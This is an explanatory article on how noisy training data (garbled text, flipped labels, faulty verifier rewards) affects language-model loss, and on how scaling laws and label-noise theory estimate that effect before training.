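# How noise in training data affects language models, and how to measure it before training

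## Kinds of noise and the scaling laws used to predict its effect

Noise in training data is the part of a dataset that is wrong, such as web text that a scraper turned into gibberish, a support ticket filed under the wrong topic, a mistaken answer key, or a reward for a program that does not work. Any dataset large enough to train a language model contains some noise. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists factual inaccuracies, grammatical errors and semantically inconsistent statements among the usual defects of web-scale text. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported error rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real-world labelled datasets.

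A developer who suspects that some of a dataset is wrong wants to know how much money the errors will cost before paying for a training run. Cleaning the data may cost more than the lost performance is worth, and a developer can often afford a large run only once. Estimating the loss requires a formula that relates errors to performance, and most attempts at one start from a 2022 scaling law that has no term for noise.

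### Where noise enters training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and its parameters are adjusted to make the actual next token more likely. Noise at this stage is mostly garbled text. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces it to decoding errors, anti-crawling measures and unmaintained websites. Some of it is random by nature, such as hash codes, the long strings of digits and letters that identify files (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*). A garbled token does harm both as a target that the model tries to predict and as context for the tokens after it.

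The stages after pretraining use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. The report on the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model prompts with the desired answers, so noise here means a wrong answer or, for a model that sorts texts into categories, a wrong label. Preference tuning pushes the model towards responses that a judge scores higher, so noise here means a bad judgement. Developers who train on checkable tasks such as mathematics often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning.

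Reinforcement learning gives the model no example answer to copy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The model produces a group of answers to one prompt, and a verifier (a program, an answer key or another model) gives each a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the accepted answer is wrong, the update makes that mistake more likely and any correct answers in the group less likely.

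A false positive rewards an incorrect answer, such as a program that passes because the tests miss a corner case. A false negative rejects a correct answer. For example, a checker that compares strings may refuse "0.5" when the key has "1/2". JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose programmatic checks over a learned reward model because noise from the model's errors could dominate the training signal. Programmatic checks also make errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

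### Symmetric, confusable-pair and item-dependent noise

Two datasets with the same error rate can contain very different errors. Song and colleagues describe the pattern of errors with a table of probabilities T, where T_ij is the chance that an item whose true label is i is labeled j.

Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. With c options and a noise rate τ, each label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and turns into each wrong one with probability τ/(c − 1). For example, if a system sorts support tickets into twelve topics and 20% of the labels are wrong, each of the eleven wrong topics receives about 1.8% of the tickets about login problems.

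Confusable-pair noise sends all of those errors to the same wrong option. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, created it for such a ticket sorter by replacing a label with the wrong option to which models trained on clean data gave the highest probability. This turned login questions into password questions, a block at a time. The choice of wrong option might matter because, with twelve options and symmetric noise, the true label remains the most common label for its class until the noise rate passes 92%. When every error goes to the same wrong option, the two labels tie at 50%.

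In item-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the item. "I forgot my password" is hard to misfile, whereas "it won't let me in since I changed it" could go to either topic, and annotators will make most of their mistakes on tickets like the second. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this as the more realistic kind and simulates it by giving each image an error probability derived from a model's predictions and uncertainty. Most noise experiments use one of the simpler kinds because experimenters can produce them with a random number generator and a table.

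Gupta and Joshi draw a similar distinction for rewards. They call a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. For garbled text, the closest equivalent to symmetric noise is a string of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Ru and colleagues generated their noise in roughly this way.

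### Loss, perplexity and downstream accuracy

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a loss of 2 nats has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. When the loss rises by a small amount, perplexity rises by about that fraction, so 0.02 nats more loss means about 2% more perplexity.

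Downstream accuracy is the share of correct answers on a task that people want the model for. It usually improves as loss falls, but not reliably enough for loss to replace it in judging the effect of noise. Ru and colleagues trained one model on text with 5% uniformly random tokens and another on text with 5% of tokens drawn from a narrow bell curve over the vocabulary. The second model had the lower loss on clean text. But with a simple linear classifier on top of each model, the second averaged 69.8% accuracy on four text classification tasks, while the first averaged 71.1%. With a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, the second was slightly ahead, at 71.1% to 70.9%. These results are weak evidence of harm, but decent evidence that a difference in loss does not settle which of two noisy datasets gives the more useful model.

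### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers fit it to many small, cheap runs because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, finding the best configuration by training many large models would be prohibitively expensive. The best-known one takes its name from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens at the low end and over 400 billion at the high end. They fitted the final losses with

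L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. A/N^α is the loss added because a finite model cannot represent every pattern in the language. Doubling the parameters cuts this term by about 21%. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and doubling the data cuts it by about 18%.

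Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it 0.08 for the model term, 0.16 for the data term and 1.69 for the floor, for a total loss of 1.94, or a perplexity of 6.9. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its terms are 0.05, 0.25 and 1.69, for a total of 1.99. The two models took about the same computation to train, which is roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla performed better across a wide range of tasks, and the field adopted a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter as a result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Many developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes less computation to run.

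The law's constants depend on how it is fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to 240 of the original results, which they read off a published chart. They got A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172. These differ from the original constants partly because of rounding. The original fit had β = 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the difference came from an optimiser that stopped too early. The choice of constants makes a large difference when estimating the effect of bad data. At Chinchilla's size, losing half of the training text raises the predicted loss by 0.035 nats with the 2022 constants and by 0.022 with the refitted ones.

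The law assumes that data quality is fixed. Only N and D vary, so any effect of quality is absorbed into the constants. Those constants were fitted to one collection, MassiveText, which was 45% web pages and 30% books, with the rest made up of news, code, Wikipedia and another web dataset called C4. On C4 alone, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a floor of about 1.87 and a shared exponent of 0.35 for both terms. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) criticise existing laws for assuming fixed quality and add a quality term to the formula. Any such term requires a measured noise rate, and published noise rates don't all measure the same thing.

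### What a noise rate counts

Experimenters can add noise to clean data or replace clean data with it. The noise rate is the noisy share of the total, so adding 50 garbled documents to 100 clean ones gives a rate of 50/150, or 33%, rather than 50%. Zhang and colleagues used both methods at matched rates. For a rate of α, they either inserted nα/(1 − α) noise tokens into a document of n clean ones or overwrote each token with probability α. At a rate of 20%, insertion adds 250 tokens to a 1,000-token document and interrupts the original text but preserves it, while overwriting destroys about 200 of the original tokens. In models of 540 million parameters, at a rate of 55% and with only five different noise tokens, insertion led more often than overwriting to divergence, a rise in loss from which the run does not recover.

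Ru and colleagues trained every model for 300,000 steps, so a model with 20% noise in its data was also trained on less clean text than the model without noise. When they compared models after equal amounts of clean text, the already small gap in loss became even smaller.

Noise may also spoil only part of an item. Subramanyam and colleagues define quality Q as one minus the corruption rate. They give the example of 10% corrupted tokens, which makes Q = 0.9, but in their experiments they calculate Q from the share of corrupted samples. In the language-modelling runs they swapped half of the tokens in each corrupted sample, so a dataset with 25% corrupted samples got Q = 0.75 although only 12.5% of its tokens were wrong. For a dataset in which a quarter of the tokens are garbage, the right comparison is therefore their results at Q = 0.5, the lowest quality they tested, and not at Q = 0.75.

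The flip rate for noisy labels can overstate how many are wrong, because a label replaced at random may be replaced with the correct one. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that a flip rate α may be defined with or without the true label among the possible replacements. If the true label is included, the error rate is α(c − 1)/c, where c is the number of possible labels. A flip rate of 40% then makes 30% of labels wrong with four possible labels, and 20% with two.

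A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of incorrect answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects, so neither gives the fraction of all rewards that are wrong. Suppose both rates are 10% and the model solves 10% of problems. Out of 100 answers, the verifier rejects one of the 10 correct ones and accepts 9 of the 90 incorrect ones. Ten of the 100 rewards are wrong, but half of the 18 accepted answers are incorrect. As the model improves, the share of accepted answers that are incorrect falls, even if the verifier stays the same.

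Finally, researchers usually measure a noise rate against a baseline they assume is clean. Subramanyam and colleagues assign Q = 1 to their filtered web text before they add any noise. Khan and Misri trained on labels that a language model had written, and a second model disagreed with 3.5% of the labels in their test sets. A stated rate can also be too high. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's supposedly wrong answers as deliberately bad labels, and 16.4% of those labels proved to be correct.

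### Four views of what noise does

One view is that noise acts like a loss of data and so lowers the effective value of D, which means a noisy dataset trains a model about as well as a smaller clean one. Another is that large models absorb random noise, so it harms them far less than its rate suggests. When Ru and colleagues made 20% of the data random, for example, loss rose by about 1%. Khan and Misri's results support a third view, that plausible wrong labels do more harm than their rate suggests. In their tests, 20% confusable-pair noise lowered a ticket classifier's accuracy by 7.4 points, while the same amount of symmetric noise lowered it by 3.4. A fourth view is that data quality changes the scaling curve itself, through β or E, in which case more data of the same kind may never close the gap with clean data.

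## The view that noise acts like a loss of data

If noise acts like a loss of data, every noisy dataset is equivalent to a smaller clean one, and a developer can make up for the errors by collecting more of the same data. In the Chinchilla law, this means replacing the dataset size D with an effective data size kD, where k is the share of the dataset that still counts. The data term becomes B/(kD)^β, so noise raises the coefficient from B to B·k^−β and leaves the exponent and the loss floor unchanged.

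If noise acts like a loss of data, the gap in loss between noisy and clean data should shrink as both datasets grow. Removing much of the data should also raise the loss only slightly. For example, removing half of Chinchilla's training text would raise the model's loss by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats.

Proofs dating back to 1988 support this view for wrong labels and give k as a function of the noise rate. The evidence for garbled text is weaker and comes from curve fitting.

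### The price of flipped labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked how many examples a learner needs when some are labelled wrongly. In their example, a customs official must learn to recognise smugglers by their appearance and behaviour. The official searches every traveller for a while, records the results, and then chooses a rule. Some records are wrong because the search missed hidden contraband or because someone else put contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. Angluin and Laird assume that each record is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and that η is below one half. The official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

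Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a record when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the records. Every other rule disagrees with more, so the correct rule still comes out best on average, but the noise makes the differences between rules smaller. With η = 0.2, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 32% of the records, and the correct rule disagrees with 20%. The gap is 12 percentage points, compared with 20 if the records were clean.

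The random error in a measured frequency falls with the square root of the number of observations, so telling apart two frequencies that differ by g takes a number of observations proportional to 1/g². Noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, and therefore multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes out the full bound. A sample of

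m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples is enough, where H is the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate that the learner will tolerate and δ the risk of ending up with a worse rule than that. Angluin and Laird's official accepts an error rate of 20% and a 2% risk of failure. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives 576 travellers if all the records are right, about 1,600 if 20% are wrong and about 14,400 if 40% are wrong. At 50% the records contain no information and no sample is large enough. Read the other way, a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped is worth (1 − 0.4)² = 36% of its size.

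The formula gives a sample size that is sufficient, but a better method or proof might reduce it. It certainly overestimates the number needed for clean records. When there are no errors, a single disagreement eliminates a rule, and a simpler argument in Angluin and Laird shows that 54 travellers would be enough. Diochnos notes that Laird later tightened the bound for noisy labels too, so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, the noise factor cannot be removed in the worst case. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples needed in that case grows in proportion to 1/((1 − 2η)²ε) for any learner, even one with a quantum computer that receives its examples as quantum states.

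This can hold even when the errors are deliberate. Diochnos also analyses an adversary who is given a random 20% of the labels, for example, and chooses which of them to flip. This adversary can't force the learner to collect more examples than random flipping would. The result no longer holds if the adversary can replace the items along with their labels. Guaranteeing an error rate below ε then requires the share of replaced examples to stay below ε/(1 + ε), however much data there is. For an error rate of 10%, that limit is about 9%. So k is meaningful only for errors that average out.

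### Deriving the factor from a corrected loss

Counting disagreements works for a list of yes-or-no rules, but a neural network learns by lowering a loss. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to compute, from noisy labels alone, a loss that is right on average. Write ℓ(y) for the loss that a prediction would get if the label were y, and y′ for the other label. When both labels flip at the same rate η, the corrected loss is

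ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − η)·ℓ(y) − η·ℓ(y′)] / (1 − 2η)

The corrected loss penalizes disagreement with the recorded label and subtracts an amount to account for the chance that the label is wrong. If η = 0.2 and the original loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, a prediction that agrees with the recorded label has a corrected loss of (0 − 0.2)/0.6 = −1/3, and one that disagrees has a corrected loss of 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. A correct prediction agrees with the recorded label 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. A wrong prediction agrees 20% of the time, so its average loss is 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1. Both averages match the losses that clean labels would give.

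The correction widens the gap between the two possible losses from 1 to 1/(1 − 2η) = 5/3. The random error of an average is proportional to the spread of the values divided by the square root of their number. The learner therefore needs (5/3)² = 2.78 times as many examples to offset the wider spread, and 1/2.78 is again 36%.

The risk bound in Natarajan and colleagues is more general, because it lets the two labels have different flip rates, ρ₊ and ρ₋. The effect of the noise on that bound is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). They tested their methods on a synthetic dataset and got more than 88% accuracy after flipping 40% of the labels. By the formula, that much noise is equivalent to keeping only 4% of the data, which is evidently still enough when the problem is easy and there are many examples.

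van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extended the correction to any table of label errors that is known and can be inverted. This makes it possible to compare symmetric with confusable-pair noise on the theory's own terms. For the ticket sorter with twelve topics and symmetric noise, 1 − 2η becomes 1 − 12η/11. At a noise rate of 20% that is 0.78, so the dataset is worth about 61% of its size. Now suppose the same 20% of errors swap topics in pairs, so that login questions become password questions and the reverse. Each pair is then a two-label problem, and the dataset is back to 36%. Khan and Misri's ticket classifier also lost more accuracy to confusable-pair noise than to symmetric noise, so that result doesn't by itself count against treating noise as lost data.

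Their conclusion about rates matters most for scaling. If excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n with clean labels, where n is the number of examples, it does so with noisy labels too, but with a larger constant. The same holds in the easier case where a perfect classifier exists and the error falls in proportion to 1/n. This is the theoretical version of the claim that noise changes B but not β or E. It is less clear how large the constant must be. For arbitrary losses, van Rooyen and Williamson could prove only that noise multiplies the data needed by at least 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.67 at 20% noise, and they say they don't know whether this lower bound or their upper bound is the loose one. The 2016 result gives the squared factor for the setting that Angluin and Laird studied.

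These proofs all assume that errors fall at random among items with the same true label. If the noise depends on the item, the correction uses the wrong error rate for nearly every item.

### Gaussian noise and channel capacity

The argument is shorter for numerical targets. Suppose each target is the true value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The average of D such targets has variance σ²/D, so doubling both the noise variance and the number of targets leaves the precision unchanged. If clean data has noise variance σ₀², the effective size of the noisy data is D·σ₀²/σ². Subramanyam and colleagues give this as one motivation for their scaling law.

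*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) extends the proof to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. With enough computation, the excess error is of order ξ²/n, where ξ² is the noise variance and n the number of training examples, and no method can improve on that order. The proof is for squared error and for networks so wide that training barely moves their parameters, so it is only a guide to how real language models behave. It does suggest that a developer who accepts worse and worse text to get more of it may raise ξ² as fast as n, in which case the extra data would not reduce the excess error.

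The other argument comes from information theory. It treats labelling as a noisy channel between the true label and the recorded one, whose capacity is the most information that can get through. A correct yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, each carries at most 0.28 bits, which suggests an effective size of 28%. This differs from the 36% above because capacity describes the best possible code and the earlier bound describes a learning problem, but both figures are far below 80%, the share of labels that are correct.

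If the wrong 20% of labels were missing instead, 80% of the data would remain. Wrong labels reduce the effective size of the dataset further, to 36% of its original size, because the learner treats each one as evidence that correct labels must outweigh. Finding and deleting the wrong labels would therefore raise the effective size from 36% to 80% without collecting any new data.

This helps interpret the results for text. Suppose a dataset of size D has a clean share Q and an effective size of D·Q^p. If p = 1, the corrupted part adds nothing. If p is below 1, the model still learns something from the corrupted part, and if p is above 1, the corrupted part does harm. For binary labels with 20% flipped, Q is 0.8 and p is about 4.6.

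### A scaling law with a quality term

The idea of counting only the useful part of a training text is older than the laws that include a noise rate. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, had proposed a measure of "effective training tokens" in 2024, based on properties such as how far the text can be compressed. Subramanyam and colleagues tied the quality term to a corruption rate that an experimenter can set:

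L = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E

With Q = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. A lower Q inflates the data term, and γ determines by how much.

They fitted the formula to two tasks. The first was English-to-German translation, with a model of about 133 million parameters and datasets of 500,000, 1 million and 2 million sentence pairs from web pages. They corrupted a pair by replacing half of its tokens with padding, a meaningless filler token. The second was language modelling on C4, with a small eight-layer model trained for one pass over 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens. Here they replaced tokens with others from the vocabulary.

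Both tasks used seven quality levels, from no samples corrupted (Q = 1) to half corrupted (Q = 0.5). With three dataset sizes and three independent draws of the data, this made 63 runs per task. Within a draw, each larger dataset contained the smaller ones. Almost nothing else varied, so the design is well suited to isolating the effect of noise.

They fitted the constants both by least squares and with the Huber method, which gives outlying runs less influence. The Huber fit for translation has B = 139.6, β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173. For language modelling it has B = 1,441.5, β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401, with a floor of 3.44. The floor is so high because each task had only one model size, so the model term A/N^α is part of it.

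The loss penalty for corrupted data is the difference between the law at Q and the law at 1:

ΔL = B·D^−β·(Q^−γ − 1)

D is the number of tokens for both language modelling and translation. The translation datasets have about 37, 73 and 147 million tokens. For language modelling at 1 billion tokens, B·D^−β is 0.39. If half of the documents are corrupted, Q^−γ is 0.5^−0.401 = 1.32, so the loss rises by 0.39 × 0.32, or about 0.13 nats. At 10 billion tokens, B·D^−β is 0.16 and the loss rises by 0.05 nats. Corrupting half of the documents therefore raises perplexity by about 13% for the smaller dataset and 5% for the larger one.

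The paper's appendix lists the loss of every run, so we can compare these predictions with the actual losses. The losses below are averages over the three draws.

| Task and dataset size | Loss, clean | Loss, half of samples corrupted | Measured penalty | Penalty from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 37 million tokens | 1.849 | 2.095 | 0.246 | 0.23 |
| Translation, 73 million | 1.571 | 1.794 | 0.223 | 0.19 |
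| Translation, 147 million | 1.356 | 1.466 | 0.110 | 0.16 |
| Language modelling, 100 million | 4.403 | 4.701 | 0.298 | 0.31 |
| Language modelling, 1 billion | 3.824 | 3.953 | 0.129 | 0.13 |
| Language modelling, 10 billion | 3.582 | 3.669 | 0.087 | 0.05 |

The penalty shrinks as the data grows in both tasks, as it should if noise acts like lost data, but the law mispredicts how fast. In language modelling, the penalty at 10 billion tokens is 0.087, about 70% more than the fit predicts. In translation, the penalty falls faster than predicted. These errors are easy to overlook because the law still predicts total loss well. At 10 billion tokens, its prediction is 0.014 too high for the clean loss and 0.023 too low for the noisy loss. Both errors are small relative to a total loss of 3.6, but together they make the predicted penalty 0.037 too low.

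### What the corrupted samples were worth

Subramanyam and colleagues report that effective data falls more slowly than quality, so a dataset with half of its samples corrupted would be worth more than a clean dataset half its size. They base this on γ, which is well below 1 in both tasks, whereas simple theories of effective sample size suggest 1 or more. They attribute the difference to the redundancy of language, since a damaged sentence still has intact words and grammar.

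The comparison with 1 uses the wrong exponent. γ describes how the loss responds to quality, and the loss responds weakly to the amount of data as well. To get a number of tokens, Q has to go inside the same power as D:

B/(D^β·Q^γ) = B/(D·Q^(γ/β))^β

The effective data size is therefore D·Q^(γ/β), so γ/β is the exponent to compare with 1. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the same structure and defines γ as β times the exponent on usable information.

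For translation, the published constants give γ/β = 0.173/0.250, or about 0.7. A dataset with half of its pairs corrupted is worth as much as a clean dataset 62% of its size, so the claim holds, and each corrupted pair is worth about a quarter of a clean one. For language modelling, the ratio is 0.401/0.396, or about 1.0, and the dataset is worth 50% of its size, so the corrupted half adds almost nothing. The least-squares constants give similar ratios, 0.70 for translation and 0.98 for language modelling. When the team tested the language models on text from outside the training distribution, the fitted ratio was 0.86, which would make a corrupted document worth about a tenth of a clean one.

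At Q = 0.5, a quarter of all tokens were wrong, but the effect was equivalent to losing half the dataset, as if each wrong token also removed roughly one good token. That is plausible, since every swapped token is also part of the context for the tokens after it. The contrast with translation fits the previous section's distinction between blanks and errors, because a padding token is recognisable as a gap, while a random word looks like any other word. Subramanyam and colleagues similarly suggest that swapped tokens mislead the model about which words go together. However, the two tasks also differ in model, data and objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the noise.

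At the largest size, the corrupted documents did more harm than the fit suggests. On clean text, the loss fell from 3.824 at 1 billion tokens to 3.582 at 10 billion. Since such curves flatten as data grows, a clean run on 5 billion tokens would have reached 3.655 or lower. The run on 10 billion tokens with half of the documents corrupted reached 3.669, so training on only the 5 billion clean tokens would have produced a slightly better model with half the computation. This comparison doesn't depend on where the clean curve levels off, and the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which differed by no more than 0.006. A curve through the three clean results puts the effective size of the noisy dataset at about a third of its actual size, compared with about half at 1 billion tokens, though the estimate of a third does depend on where the curve levels off.

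If k falls from a half to a third as the dataset grows, then noise is not equivalent to losing a fixed share of the data, and a change in the exponent or the floor would describe it better. One point at the end of one series can't establish that, but experiments by Yang also suggest it. Yang trained a GPT-2 model of 355 million parameters on short stories and replaced some tokens with a mask, a special token that stands for a blank. As the dataset grew from 500,000 to 2 million stories, the overall share of masked tokens rose from 10% to 20%. Under the ξ²/n formula, with the noise variance proportional to the masked share, the penalty should have halved, but it stayed at 0.29 to 0.30 nats. The model trained on 2 million noisy stories had a loss of 1.73, which was worse than the 1.59 reached with 500,000 clean stories.

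Part of that penalty probably comes from the model learning to predict masks, not from a shortage of data. A model trained on text with one token in five masked may learn to assign a fifth of its probability to masks. That alone would raise its loss on clean text by 0.22 nats, however many stories it was trained on. The effect should be weaker in the C4 experiment, where the noise was concentrated in some of the documents and a model could detect from the first few lines whether a document was noisy. So even for random noise, the exchange rate depends on how the errors are distributed over the dataset, which a single number Q doesn't capture.

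The exchange rate also depends on how the model is trained. When Subramanyam and colleagues repeated the language-modelling fit at other learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), γ stayed near 0.39 at a rate somewhat below the usual one. At a rate a hundred times lower, γ was 0.04, because the model had learned too little for the quality of its data to matter. At five times the usual rate, where training was unstable, it was 0.18. Estimating γ from a badly tuned run will therefore make noise look less harmful than it is.

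The experiments leave most of the practical question open. The noise was artificial and random, the datasets had at most 10 billion tokens, and the team measured loss but didn't test the models on any downstream task. The most important gap is model size. The law has a term for the number of parameters, N, and adds the effect of quality separately, which implies that the same corrupted text would raise the loss of a model a hundred times larger by the same number of nats. The 126 runs don't test this because they used only one model per task.

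## The view that large models absorb random noise

Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, so training on them may do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and it still got more than 90% of new digits right. Larger networks tolerated the noise better than smaller ones.

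For language models, the harm from noise depends heavily on where the noise is. Ru and colleagues added stretches of gibberish to real text, and at a noise rate of 20% the loss of a GPT-2 model rose by about 0.03 nats. Liu and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, gave the model intact text but made some of the target tokens incorrect. At a noise rate of 23%, the loss of a GPT-2 model of the same size rose by 0.30 nats, about ten times as much.

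### Gibberish added to real text

Ru and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, an open copy of the web text that OpenAI used for GPT-2. The dataset has about 8 billion tokens. They appended random tokens to it so that noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. They made about 100 of the random tokens more frequent than the rest, because real gibberish also has a few very common tokens. Each model trained on 197 billion tokens, about 25 passes over the clean dataset.

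With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. Models of this size reach a loss of about 2.9 nats on OpenWebText, so 1% is 0.03 nats, or 3% more perplexity. Training remained stable at every noise rate. A larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained with 5% noise, had a loss 0.01 to 0.03 nats higher than its clean counterpart at three points during training.

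A percentage of noise is not comparable to a percentage change in loss, as Ru and colleagues imply when they call the effect disproportionately small, because much of the loss would remain with any dataset. The Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 2.5% below Gopher's, but that difference changed how the field trains models.

It is better to compare the effect of noise with the effect of losing the clean text it displaced. With 20% noise, a fifth of the training steps went to gibberish. By the 2022 Chinchilla constants, losing a fifth of the data in a run of 197 billion tokens should raise the loss by about 0.02 nats. This estimate is rough, because the constants come from a different collection of text and the formula ignores repetition, but it is close to the measured increase of 0.03. The gibberish therefore seems to have wasted training steps and done little other harm. This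 is compatible with the view that noise acts like a loss of data, if a garbled document has no training value.

The design also gave every model all 8 billion clean tokens to learn from, and the model with 20% noise saw each of them about 20 times instead of 25. In the language-modelling runs that Subramanyam and colleagues used for their law with a quality term, corrupted documents replaced clean ones and the models made only one pass through the data, so noise could do more damage.

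### Why gibberish barely disturbs real text

A string of random tokens almost never occurs in a real document, so what a model learns about the continuation of gibberish need not affect how it continues "The capital of France is". Ru and colleagues turn this into a proof by assuming that noisy and clean text share no contexts at all. The loss on the mixed dataset then splits into two separate parts,

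α × (loss on noise) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean text)

where α is the noise rate. A model with unlimited capacity could minimise both parts at once, and the noise would cost nothing.

A real model has limited capacity and may have to sacrifice some performance on clean text to predict the noise better. Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained on clean data gives to the correct next token in clean text, calculated as e raised to minus the loss, and let p_n be the same quantity for noise. Suppose the model gives up a small amount ε of p_c and gains ε/k of p_n in return. The clean part of the loss rises by about (1 − α)ε/p_c, and the noise part falls by about αε/(k·p_n). The exchange pays only if

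α·p_c > (1 − α)·k·p_n

If it isn't worthwhile, the best model for clean data is also the best for the mixed data. If it is, Ru and colleagues show that the model gives up at most three times the difference between the two sides, as long as α is below one third and k is large enough.

The result depends on k, the amount of clean-text probability the model loses for each unit of probability it gains on noise. k should be high, because random tokens contain almost nothing to learn. A clean loss of 2.9 nats means that p_c is 0.055. If the model only guesses uniformly among the 50,256 tokens in its vocabulary when it reads noise, p_n is 0.00002, and k must be at least about 700 for 20% noise to have no effect. Ru and colleagues estimated k from their training runs and found it well above 1. The proposition therefore explains why the effect of noise can be small, but it does not predict the 1%.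 It also describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

It does make one prediction they could test. Noise that is easier to predict has a higher p_n, which makes the exchange less favorable and should protect the clean text. The bell-curve noise described earlier is easier to predict than uniform noise, because its lowest possible loss is about 7.6 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform noise. At a noise rate of 5%, the model trained with bell-curve noise did have the lower loss on clean text.

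Rolnick and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classification, where wrong labels did the most harm on images that resembled the ones the network had to classify. They added randomly labelled images to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell when the extra images came from CIFAR-10 itself, fell about half as much when they came from a related dataset, and did not fall at any noise rate when they were white noise.

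### Accuracy on downstream tasks

Ru and colleagues warn that noise may harm downstream tasks even when it hardly changes the loss. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the linear classifiers they trained on top of each frozen model.

| Task | No noise | 5% random | 20% random | 5% bell-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 86.71 ± 0.85 | 86.92 ± 0.98 | 86.60 ± 1.28 | 85.22 ± 0.24 |
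| Film reviews, five classes | 49.19 ± 0.32 | 49.04 ± 0.11 | 49.45 ± 0.78 | 46.15 ± 0.51 |
| Newsgroup topics | 63.12 ± 0.37 | 63.27 ± 0.79 | 63.47 ± 0.64 | 63.72 ± 0.35 |
| Customer reviews | 85.65 ± 0.88 | 85.30 ± 0.63 | 85.32 ± 0.60 | 84.06 ± 0.74 |
| Average | 71.16 | 71.13 | 71.26 | 69.78 |

Uniform random noise made no measurable difference. Between no noise and 20% noise, scores rose slightly on two tasks and fell slightly on two others, all within the error bars.

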